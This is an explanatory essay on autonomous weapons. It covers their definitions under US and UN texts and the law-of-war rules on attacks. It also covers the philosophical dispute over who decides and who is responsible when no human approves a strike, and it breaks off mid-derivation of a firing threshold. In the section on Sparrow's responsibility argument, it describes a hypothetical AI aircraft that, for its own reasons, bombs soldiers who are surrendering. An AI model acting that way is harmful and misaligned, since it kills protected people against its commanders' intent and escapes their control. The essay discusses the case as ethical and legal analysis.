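# Removing the Human Final Decision from Autonomous Weapons: What Selection Algorithms Settle in Advance

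## What autonomous weapons are and what the law asks of an attacker

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves are one example, and some definitions also include land mines. Newer software can recognize vehicles and people in camera images, which widens the range of targets armed forces might use these weapons against. Because no person decides at the moment of attack, a rule that somebody wrote or trained beforehand has to select the target, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about how much such a rule can settle in advance.

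### How governments define them

The United States adopted an official definition of autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if after activation it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target means to use force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

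States also discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), describes them as any combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the group's final report of September 2026 also includes a characterisation. Neither description is binding yet. The treaty's review conference that November agreed to two more years of work but not to negotiate binding rules, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

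The UN wording adds the verb "identify", which could have made it much narrower than the American wording. Someone always has to tell a weapon what to look for, and a government might argue that this person, not the weapon, had identified the target. Under the 2025 draft, that argument fails because a system still fits the description even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

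A larger difference is that the US directive takes account of how people intend to use a weapon, while the UN group went by capability. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which their users intend to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This includes some homing missiles that lock on after launch, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the objects the operator chose, even though the seeker may well be able to home in on any similar vehicle. In a machine-made United Nations transcript of the UN group's September 2026 session, the chair explains that classification depends entirely on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. On that reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode seems to count as autonomous even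 if its owner says that the mode is not what the weapon is for. It is less clear how the UN wording would treat the American homing missiles.

The two texts nearly agree on groups of targets. Under the directive, an operator may select "a specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a weapon that attacks only within that formation remains semi-autonomous. Choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a specific group. The UN chair made the same distinction. Personnel who pick out a formation themselves have made the selection, but a weapon that searches a whole class of objects for something to hit is making it for them.

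Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether to include mines. The US directive excludes them, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, considers them unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The UN draft leaves open whether to exclude certain types of system. It also covers uses that only injure people or damage objects, even though the UN label includes the word "lethal".

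### From sensor reading to attack

The same mechanism underlies these definitions, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes it most plainly. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The system sorts these readings and compares them with a target profile, the set of sensed features it treats as marking a target. The profile for a type of military vehicle might combine an infrared or radar signature with a speed and a direction. If the readings fit the profile, the weapon applies force.

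The selection algorithm is the rule that turns sensor readings into a choice of target. Engineers can write it as a few conditions or train it on examples, and it need not involve artificial intelligence. In a pressure mine, the sensor is a plate and the profile is a weight, so anything heavy enough fits. A more complex system can combine several sensors and tell one kind of vehicle from another, but its profile still describes a type of target rather than a particular one. The ICRC notes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Someone who fires a missile at a chosen building knows most or all of this before launch.

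Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and firing. A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop an attack, but does not have to approve it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody can approve or stop it. Weapons with a human on the loop or out of it both count as autonomous. The US directive explicitly classes an "operator-supervised" weapon, which a person can override, as autonomous because it can fire without that person. The United States has no rule that a human must be in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials and commentators sometimes cite one.

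A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon. It may have nobody on board, but a human operator elsewhere can still make every decision about targets and force, as A News explains. The ICRC's definition depends on who or what selects the target and applies the force, so a drone does not become an autonomous weapon just because it can navigate by itself or keep its aim on a target that someone has already chosen. The same aircraft can therefore be an autonomous weapon or not depending on its software, and the US directive provides for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

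Unlike autonomous weapons, decision-support systems propose targets to a person, who formally decides. The idea goes back at least to the late 1950s, when the United States began to direct its air defences with a network called SAGE. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks, showed operators which defences were in range of an intruder, and left the operators to order the engagement. Later it could send updates directly to the firing units. Recent examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to help identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, warns against automatically treating these as autonomous weapons, since they help identify targets but do not carry out attacks themselves. The classification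 depends on who formally decides, even if that person gives the decision little thought.

### Three systems

A warship's close-in weapon system is the standard example of an autonomous weapon that worries few people. It is a last defence against missiles that have got past everything else, and a crew may have only seconds to respond. Radar tracks the incoming object, and if its speed and direction fit the profile of an attacking missile, the system can open fire. A person is normally on the loop. The ICRC describes these weapons as human-supervised, with a user who can cancel or suspend an attack. The target is military hardware, and few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does.

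With a loitering munition that seeks radars, the human knows less about what will be hit. The munition is a small, expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In this variant, the sensor picks up radio emissions, and the target profile is the signal of an air-defence radar. The person who launches it knows the kind of target, the area and roughly how long the munition can stay in the air, but may not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all. If the enemy crew switches its radar off, the munition can no longer detect it. A human can remain on the loop only with a working data link and an attentive operator, and is otherwise out of the loop. According to the ICRC, some loitering munitions already in use select and attack targets by themselves or have modes in which they do.

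The third system, the SGR-A1, is a sentry gun that targets people. Samsung Techwin (now Hanwha Aerospace) and Korea University developed it for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, with prototypes in 2006. Its cameras, one of them infrared, detect and track movement, a laser rangefinder measures distance, and the mount carries a light machine gun or a grenade launcher. The system treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. It prompts the person for an access code through voice recognition, and if the person does not give the right one, the possible responses range from an alarm to rubber bullets to live fire. Operators can override the system and can talk to the person through a microphone and loudspeaker.

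Whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a soldier's order is in dispute. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University concluded that the gun has a fully automatic mode as well as one controlled by a soldier, and several large news outlets have reported the same. Samsung Techwin denied this through its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak, who said in 2010 that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not automatically fire on what they detected. South Korea keeps the project highly classified, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute, and even the number of guns in service is unknown. If the automatic mode exists, the gun would seem to count as an autonomous weapon under the UN group's capability test, however soldiers use it in practice; otherwise it is an armed surveillance system with a human in the loop.

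The warship's gun is the most typical of these three. The ICRC finds that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the obvious exception. The ICRC also finds that these limits are loosening as militaries use such weapons in more places and against more kinds of target.

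### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the weapon. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, and never civilians as such. Fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender are also protected, and if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume they are. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military by nature. Others become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can later lose that status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus becomes a lawful target and then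 stops being one, without any change in its appearance.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. It applies even when the target itself is lawful. It allows some civilian harm and gives no figure for how much is excessive. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to verify the target, choose means and timing that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

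Suppose a commander learns that an enemy rocket launcher has stopped beside an occupied apartment block. Distinction allows her to aim at the launcher but not at the residents. Proportionality requires her to estimate how many residents the blast would probably kill or injure, and to judge whether that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the launcher now. The advantage is greater if the launcher is about to fire on her troops than if it has run out of rockets. She must also take precautions, which include checking that the vehicle really is a launcher, considering a smaller warhead or waiting until it drives off, and stopping the attack if a crowd of residents comes out into the street and the expected harm becomes excessive.

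All these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the UN draft puts it. An autonomous weapon, like a rifle, cannot break the law of war. When it hits a civilian, the legal question is whether the people who planned, ordered or launched the attack did what the law required.

The law judges those people by what they knew, or should have found out, before the attack and while they could still stop it. That is why the proportionality rule refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage. A strike is not unlawful merely because it kills people whom no reasonable check would have revealed, and a reckless strike is still unlawful if the street happens to be empty.

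An attacker using an autonomous weapon has to look further ahead, because the person who activates it does not know which strike will follow. The ICRC, which wants new restrictions on these weapons, reads the law as requiring commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. The UN experts' draft is less sweeping, but it would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

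Suppose a commander launches the radar-seeking munition at noon over an area where, as far as she can tell, every radar stands in open country. At two o'clock a crew moves its radar next to a clinic and switches it on. The radar's signal hasn't changed, so the munition attacks it. If the commander had a link to the munition and could see the clinic, she would have had to reassess the attack and perhaps call it off. If she had no link, the legality of the launch depends on whether she should have foreseen such a move at noon.

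## Who decides when no human approves the attack

When the radar-seeking munition dives at the radar beside the clinic, nobody is deciding to attack that radar. The commander made her decision two hours earlier, before the crew moved it, and the engineers who wrote the target profile may have finished their work years before. One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine has made a decision that only a person should make. A more careful version grants that people did decide, and objects that they did so too early and without knowing enough. It runs as follows:

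1. A weapon that attacks without human approval must carry a rule that leads from sensor data to an attack.
2. Any such rule shares out risk among people.
3. Its authors fix the rule before they know the circumstances of the attack.
4. Law and morality require a judgement about those circumstances.
5. So removing the human final decision makes designers choose whose safety counts, without that judgement.

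A target profile for enemy supply trucks illustrates premise 2. With a strict profile, the weapon kills fewer civilian drivers by mistake, but more enemy trucks deliver ammunition for use against friendly troops. A looser profile protects the troops better but puts more civilian drivers at risk. Whoever sets the profile trades one group's safety against the other's, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

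The conclusion is easier to dispute than the premises. It refers to designers, but a commander may set part of the rule just before launch, so it should cover anyone who sets part of the rule. It also depends on the assumption that an earlier judgement can't meet the requirement in premise 4. A defender of autonomous weapons could accept the first three premises and reply that the commander did judge the circumstances when she launched the weapon, as far as anyone could foresee them. The strength of that reply depends on what people decide at each stage.

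### The rule inside the weapon

Premise 1 seems almost trivial, because whatever determines from a weapon's sensor readings whether it fires counts as a rule. A mine's weight limit is a rule, and even a weapon that fired at random would be following one. The philosopher Miller (2025) imagines a rule with several conditions, under which a weapon shoots only at two-legged figures that carry weapons and wear uniforms of a certain colour, and only when no other two-legged figures are close by.

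In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) imagine weapons whose settings an operator could change remotely during a mission, for instance after a report that displaced civilians had entered the area. The operator would replace one rule with another but would still not approve the attack that followed.

Machine learning is a harder case because engineers who train a neural network to recognise trucks don't write down what a truck is. They supply labelled pictures, and the training process adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well enough. The finished network still turns each picture into an answer, so it contains a rule, but people may not be able to put that rule into words. If the network keeps learning in the field, an attack may follow from a rule that no person has examined.

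The real exception to premise 1 would be a machine that judged as a good officer does, by responding to whatever reasons arose in the situation. Miller thinks AI systems cannot do this, because they are not conscious and cannot recognise moral considerations as moral. If he is right, premise 1 holds for every autonomous weapon, but only because "rule" is used so broadly that it includes rules nobody chose or understood. The conclusion that designers choose whose safety counts requires more than the existence of such a rule.

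### Deciding about a type and deciding about a person

People who set a weapon's targeting rule are mostly in the same position as legislators who set the sentence for burglary. The legislators decide about burglars in general and are responsible for the law, but they do not judge any particular burglar. A judge does that, and can take account of things the legislators never thought of.

Miller distinguishes selecting targets before a mission from selecting them during it. Before the mission, planners may select one named person, such as Osama bin Laden, or a set of people, such as all enemy fighters in a given area. During the mission, someone or something must still settle whether the man in view is bin Laden, or whether he is an enemy fighter. If planners sent an autonomous weapon with facial recognition after one man, they would have decided about him in advance and left only his identification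 to the machine, which could still mistake someone else for him. Most autonomous weapons instead work from a profile of a type of target, and for these it matters a good deal when a person decides.

When engineers design the weapon, they can decide only what types of object it will target. They choose which features mark a truck as military and how closely a truck must match them, usually without knowing which country the weapon will be used in, let alone who will be driving there. If users can't change these settings, the engineers make the last human decision about what the weapon will treat as a target.

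When the commander activates the weapon, she decides about a narrower type of target, say trucks with these features, in this valley, between noon and six. She can know where the villages are and what the enemy is doing that day. If reconnaissance shows a single truck in the valley and she limits the weapon to the next ten minutes, she is close to deciding about that particular truck. Over a larger area and a longer period, she knows less about what will turn up, so her position is more like the engineers'.

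At engagement, a person in the loop decides about the truck on the screen. With the human out of the loop, nobody does. A person on the loop is harder to place, and Miller describes three situations that an override button can cover:

- The operator has enough time and information to reach an informed judgement on every target, so that letting an attack proceed is itself a decision about that target.
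- Too many attackers arrive for anyone to judge them one at a time, as when a large force of aircraft approaches. The operator can still stop the whole defence, either at the start or later, and so makes one decision about the engagement.
- A single attacker arrives so fast that the operator could physically press the button but has no time to judge whether to do so, although civilians are close by.

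In the last situation, a human makes the final decision only in name. Miller thinks that using the weapon might still be justified if the alternative were a massacre, but he then considers the role of the commanders who chose to deploy it.

Part of the human decision is made earlier, and part is no longer made at all. People still decide which types of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long. But when no human approves the attack and the target profile describes a type of object, it can happen that nobody ever decides that this truck, with this driver, is a proper target. This is also true of older weapons to some extent, since a gunner who shells an enemy trench does not decide about each soldier inside it. However, somebody chose that trench, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that the object it destroys exists.

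### The case that humans still decide

Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the United States Naval War College, wrote their article to oppose a proposed ban. They accept that software will probably remain unable to make the subjective judgements the law requires, such as how much civilian harm is excessive. They argue that people will still make these judgements, but at an earlier phase of the attack.

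In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, a person first exercises judgement when programming the weapon. That person considers the relevant variables, decides when the weapon must hold its fire, and expresses that limit in numbers that software can compare with its readings. In flight, the weapon only checks whether it has reached a limit, and if so breaks off or requests guidance from an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law. They expect armed forces to set cautious limits because no human will be there.

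Schmitt and Thurnher treat the commander's order to use the weapon as the decisive moment. She has to understand the weapon's range and blast radius, and the values built into its software. Ideally she could adjust these values. If she can't, she must judge whether the weapon will perform lawfully with them in that place. The legal test is then whether her decision was reasonable, given how many features of the surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately it did so, and how quickly the surroundings were changing. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore find the phrase "out of the loop" somewhat misleading.

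Schmitt and Thurnher make a large concession about time. When people control a weapon throughout, they can sometimes revise a decision up to the moment of impact. An autonomous weapon's settings are usually fixed at launch, or when people are last able to communicate with it. The longer ago that was, Schmitt and Thurnher write, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon. Their example is a weapon programmed using "pattern of life" analysis, a record of how people in an area normally move about, which may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks because people change their habits. This is close to granting premise 3. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree with the critics about how much an early judgement is worth, but they too think it loses value as time passes.

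Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, says more bluntly that autonomous weapons "do not make decisions" and that their programmers and commanders do (Zając 2023). He thinks people can sometimes weigh a target's military value against civilian harm hours or even days before a strike, and he bases a method for judging proportionality on that claim. But he is wary of weapons that learn such judgements from examples, since they would only imitate moral reasoning, and he prefers direct instructions where possible. His claim about who decides is most convincing for weapons that follow direct instructions, because someone can identify the instruction and the person who gave it.

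The most general argument for this view is a dilemma. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, holds that an autonomous weapon either is or is not a moral agent. If it is, it can guide itself by moral reasons and is responsible for what it does. It would also have rights or interests, so switching it off, reprogramming it or sending it to fight our wars might seriously wrong it. If it isn't, it is a human institution in physical form, and the decisions are ours. An army could in principle run the same procedure in software or in an office building full of workers, and Robillard sees no moral difference between the two. He rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that really decides but bears no responsibility for its decisions.

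Robillard makes the case more briefly in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, published on an Oxford ethics blog, and adds that people who contributed to a wrongful death are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to, and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the death, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard also warns that talk of the machine's decisions gives designers and soldiers an excuse not to examine their own. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) similarly warns that commanders may use machine outputs as "moral insulation" and come to experience killing as something technically authorised rather than as their own act.

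Robillard's comparison with an office seems right, but it proves less than he needs. A large bureaucracy can refuse an application without any member of staff having considered the applicant's case. It would be silly to say that the forms decided, and wrong to infer that some clerk must have. Robillard may have shown that no machine decided to kill the driver, but this leaves open whether any person did.

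### Learned behaviour and many hands

The claim that removing human approval only moves the decision to an earlier stage is weakest when nobody ever knew the weapon's whole rule for selecting targets. This can happen because the weapon learned the rule or because many people each contributed part of it.

Suppose engineers train a network on photographs in which most military trucks happen to be on dirt roads and most civilian trucks are in towns. The network may learn to treat a dirt road as evidence that a truck is military, which would put farmers in more danger than city drivers. No engineer chose this result, and nobody may notice it unless someone tests the network on civilian trucks in the countryside. But the engineers did choose the photographs and when to stop testing, and in doing so they chose the process that would settle whose safety counted.

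If training ends before the weapon leaves the factory, testers have at least a chance of finding the mistake. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had in mind systems that keep learning from their experience and surroundings, so that these come to shape their choices as much as their original programming does, or more. Tests before launch cannot examine rules that such a system learns afterwards. Miller answers that users can keep the unpredictability low by preventing the weapon from learning during a mission and by using it only with a small warhead, over a short range and far from civilians. These limits would help, but they would not correct any false lesson the weapon learned in training.

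The second difficulty is that many people contribute to the decision, which can happen even if the system does not learn. One team may gather the data, a contractor may label it, and a procurement officer may set the minimum accuracy. Years later, a commander picks the valley. Each might have done their part reasonably well, and none may have seen that the parts together would put farmers at risk. A reader who commented on Robillard's post argued that when the line of people is "stretched out" like this, their actions are so weakly connected to the outcome that it becomes very hard to say whom to judge. The reader suggested that there may be a responsibility gap in practice even if there is none in principle.

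Robillard had already granted that a weapon's behaviour may not match the intentions of any individual who helped to build or use it. He regards this as a normal blind spot of collective action, unrelated to the machine's autonomy. He is probably right that the problem is old, but it still matters to the victims, because an army that cannot find out who made a mistake is likely to repeat it. For such weapons, the fifth step of the argument should therefore make the weaker claim that removing the human final decision makes designers either choose whose safety counts or leave that choice to a process whose results they have only sampled.

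### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

Doubts about who decided lead to doubts about who is to blame. Sparrow's article made the problem of blame the best-known philosophical argument against autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller, who defend the weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), call it the most important argument against them, though they think the crucial moral question concerns risk rather than responsibility.

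Sparrow starts from the premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians. He regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he argues, and the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the killing happened. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. Sparrow allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, so his condition rules out a weapon only if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

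He then imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it has neither malfunctioned nor misunderstood its orders. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

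Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers who designed the system is fair only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. They may have told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a system with enough autonomy can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

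An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that the same holds for an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon in his example really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. She would then take the blame for decisions she did not control, which becomes unfair beyond some degree of autonomy.

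Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and punished only if it can suffer. Docking a robot's wages or smashing it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move us to pity and that would wrong it if it were innocent. In his view, a machine that could suffer like that would be a person, so we should mind its death in battle as much as a soldier's, and the army would lose its reason for building it.

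With all three candidates ruled out, nobody is left to hold responsible. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear full responsibility. An army could decree that the commanding officer will always answer for the machine, but it would then risk an injustice to the officer to avoid wronging the victims.

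Sparrow's argument is narrow in scope. He says that the autonomous weapons existing when he wrote were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The responsibility gap he describes arises only for machines that choose in a much stronger sense, which he leaves largely unexplained. A loitering munition that matches shapes against a profile is much closer to an artillery shell than to the aircraft in his story.

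### Replies from command and from shared responsibility

Sparrow's argument requires that a machine can decide for itself without being responsible for what it does, and Robillard's dilemma is meant to show that this is incoherent. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good reply, because children make choices for which we don't hold them fully responsible. But the example also helps Sparrow's opponents. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen, and we blame the adult who gave a child a rifle even though the adult did not pick the victims. It seems natural to also blame someone who sends out a machine that cannot be held responsible.

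Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a theory of why that might be so. He first makes the problem precise. There is a responsibility gap when something that can act but lacks moral agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been responsible. The argument that commanders fall into such a gap relies on their lack of control. Himmelreich replies that commanders control more than it seems. On his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

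- in all relevantly similar situations in which she gives the order, the outcome occurs; and
- in all relevantly similar situations in which she does not give it, the outcome does not occur.

Suppose that a weapon would attack civilians in two of 100 similar missions. The commander does not control whether it attacks civilians on this mission, because in 98 of the 100 cases she would give the same order and no such attack would follow. But she does control whether civilians face a 2 per cent risk from the weapon, because they face it in every mission she orders and in none that she doesn't. Himmelreich argues that her control over this risk partly grounds her responsibility, provided that she had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon.

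Himmelreich deals only with the commander's control, which is only part of what matters to blame, and sets aside what she knew. If the manufacturer had told her that the risk was one in a million, she would have controlled a 2 per cent risk without knowing that she was imposing it. He also allows that being responsible may sometimes mean being answerable, with a duty to explain and perhaps to apologise, rather than being blameworthy. Someone who shares Sparrow's starting point may find this too little, because the relatives want somebody to answer for the death itself and Himmelreich's commander answers only for the risk. But the artillery officer also answers only for a risk, and Sparrow was content to hold her responsible.

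*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024), a paper in *AI and Ethics*, finds that this approach looks robust in theory but raises significant concerns in practice. It concludes that these concerns alone are no reason to give up on command responsibility, and that the debate needs more empirical evidence.

Himmelreich's definition is also hard to apply to designers, whom he leaves aside. If one engineer refuses to write a piece of code, a colleague will probably write it, and the risk to civilians will be the same. The second condition then fails for the engineer and, by the same reasoning, for the colleague. No single engineer controls the risk, although the team does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, had already proposed settling responsibility for these weapons within the military chain of command as a whole. Miller explains more fully how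 several people can share responsibility.

For Miller, collective responsibility is joint responsibility. People act jointly when each does their part believing that together they will achieve an end they all share. In his main example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the man on video and confirms the report, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing. No separate group mind bears the responsibility. Miller also distinguishes this moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which comes with a person's role. An army might hold only the commander institutionally responsible for the strike, although the whole crew shares the moral responsibility.

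Miller doubts that autonomous weapons leave any gap in moral responsibility. He holds politicians and commanders responsible for the unjust harm that results if they knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He would close any gaps in law or regulation by redesigning roles so that particular people have a duty in advance to prevent the harm and answer for it if they fail.

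Miller's account fits the drone crew better than it fits the engineers. The crew members share the aim of stopping the man with the bomb. An engineer who adjusted a truck profile five years ago shares no such aim with the commander who uses it, except that both want the weapon to work. Her responsibility for the death depends mainly on what she knew or should have known, and on that point Miller's view is close to Robillard's. New roles can ensure that someone is answerable, but Sparrow's worry about fairness returns if that person has neither the time nor the information to prevent the harm. Miller seems to recognise this, since he objects to weapons that nobody can override and wants the people in control to have the technology and competence to use their moral judgement.

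### Moral blame, crimes and the responsibility of states

Much of this dispute concerns moral responsibility, and its outcome does not directly settle criminal liability. Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. Miller points out that a machine has no such state in the sense criminal law requires. Prosecutors must therefore look for it in a person.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that there is no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for the unlawful acts of fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a human can be responsible for an engagement even if no human controlled it. Someone who programs a weapon to carry out attacks that amount to war crimes is accountable for them. An operator who uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two are mixed is accountable for the crime of indiscriminate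 attack. A superior is liable if she ordered the attack, knew it was coming and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and did nothing to hold those responsible to account.

In each of these examples, someone did something culpable. The examples do not cover a careful commander whose weapon unexpectedly kills a civilian, and they may not cover a slightly careless one. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the civilian harm would be clearly excessive and the attacker knows it. Zając notes that the word "clearly" makes this the most permissive version of the rule. The doctrine that holds superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes may not cover these commanders either, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one.

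Designers are even less likely to be convicted. Schmitt and Thurnher call it spurious to suggest that designers might be guilty of war crimes, unless they specifically designed the system to commit one. Other areas of law might cover more cases. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work, points out that lawyers have long dealt with people who direct the acts of others to bad ends, and have developed doctrines for holding such people to account. Miller proposes that courts might hold a whole institution or unit criminally liable when its members were jointly to blame for a very bad outcome, and punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates.

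A state's responsibility is separate from that of individuals, and in one way simpler to establish. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Releasing a munition is such an act. The victims' government need not show which officer or engineer was at fault, or that anyone committed a crime. It does have to show that the attacking state broke a rule, and if everyone took reasonable care, that state will probably deny that it did.

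### A truck on the road six hours after launch

Suppose at noon a commander releases a loitering munition with no data link over a road that the enemy uses to supply its front line. The target profile is a six-wheeled truck of a certain length and heat signature, driving towards the front. Her intelligence officers believe all civilians have left the area. During the afternoon a few families come back for their belongings. At six o'clock a farmer drives his truck along the road with furniture in the back. The truck fits the profile, and the munition destroys it and kills him.

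The engineers chose six-wheeled trucks as the type of target, and the commander limited the attack to those that would use this road over the next six hours. No one decided whether the farmer should be attacked.

Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether it was reasonable to release the weapon at noon for six hours. The commander should have known whether people in this war often return to their homes a day or two after the fighting. If they do, six hours is a long time. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the law, she also could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon if another readily available system, such as a remotely piloted drone, would have achieved the same objective with less expected harm to civilians.

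Zając compares an autonomous weapon whose instructions no longer fit reality to a pilot who has lost radio contact and acts on old orders. He thinks the weapon's attack is no more criminal than the pilot's. The comparison holds for the commander, who in both cases could not pass on what she learned later. But Zając had in mind a chosen target whose military value has changed, and here the munition has hit the wrong kind of truck. A pilot who flew low enough might have seen a wardrobe and some chairs and turned away. The munition checks only length, heat and direction against its profile, so the furniture could not make it turn away.

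For Robillard, the munition is not a moral agent, so the inquiry must turn to the people involved. Anyone who should have foreseen the families' return shares the blame, and if nobody could have foreseen it, the death was an accident. Sparrow could agree with much of this. The munition did what its users set it to do, and its unpredictability resembles that of a shell, so on his account the commander is responsible. Himmelreich would add that the commander controlled whether people on that road faced the risk, even though she did not control whether the farmer died, and that she owes his family an explanation even if she was not to blame. Miller discusses nearly the same case, in which a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one when no human can intervene. He would spread the responsibility among those who knew or should have known of the danger, and would object to the lack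 of an override.

The commander is unlikely to be convicted of a crime on these facts, because she believed the road was free of civilians. A conviction would be much more likely if she had read a report at eleven that families were using the road every afternoon. A report at three o'clock would matter only if she had a working link to the munition and could still call off the attack. Even without a conviction, the state might owe compensation if a reasonable commander would have checked more carefully before launch.

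Suppose that the profile came from a trained network. Nearly all the military trucks in its training pictures had canvas covers, so the network learned to rely on the canvas. The farmer had thrown a sheet over his furniture to keep off the rain. The commander had read excellent test results, but the testers had used pictures similar to those in training. She still controlled whether there was a risk, but she had been badly misinformed about its size, and much of the blame shifts to the testers if they should have tried civilian trucks with covers. None of them would be a war criminal on Schmitt and Thurnher's view. If the network had instead picked up the false cue during those six hours in the air, no tester could have found it, and whoever allowed an armed munition to keep learning over a road to which people might return would face the hardest questions.

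## How a firing threshold trades one mistake against another

A network that has learned to rely on canvas covers usually produces a score between 0 and 1, which engineers can read as the probability that the object in view is a lawful target. Somebody has to set the firing threshold, the probability above which the weapon attacks. Raising the threshold has the same effect as making the truck profile stricter, in that fewer civilians die by mistake and more fighters escape, but the threshold also expresses that tradeoff as a number.

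### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a weapon has a person in view, and let p be the probability that this person is a lawful target. Let C be the weight somebody gives to the mistake of killing a civilian, and M the weight they give to the mistake of sparing a fighter. Correct decisions have zero weight.

An attack is a mistake only if the person is a civilian, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of attacking is (1 − p)C. Holding fire is a mistake only if the person is a fighter, so its expected cost is pM. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

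(1 − p)C < pM.

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + M), and therefore

p > C/(C + M).

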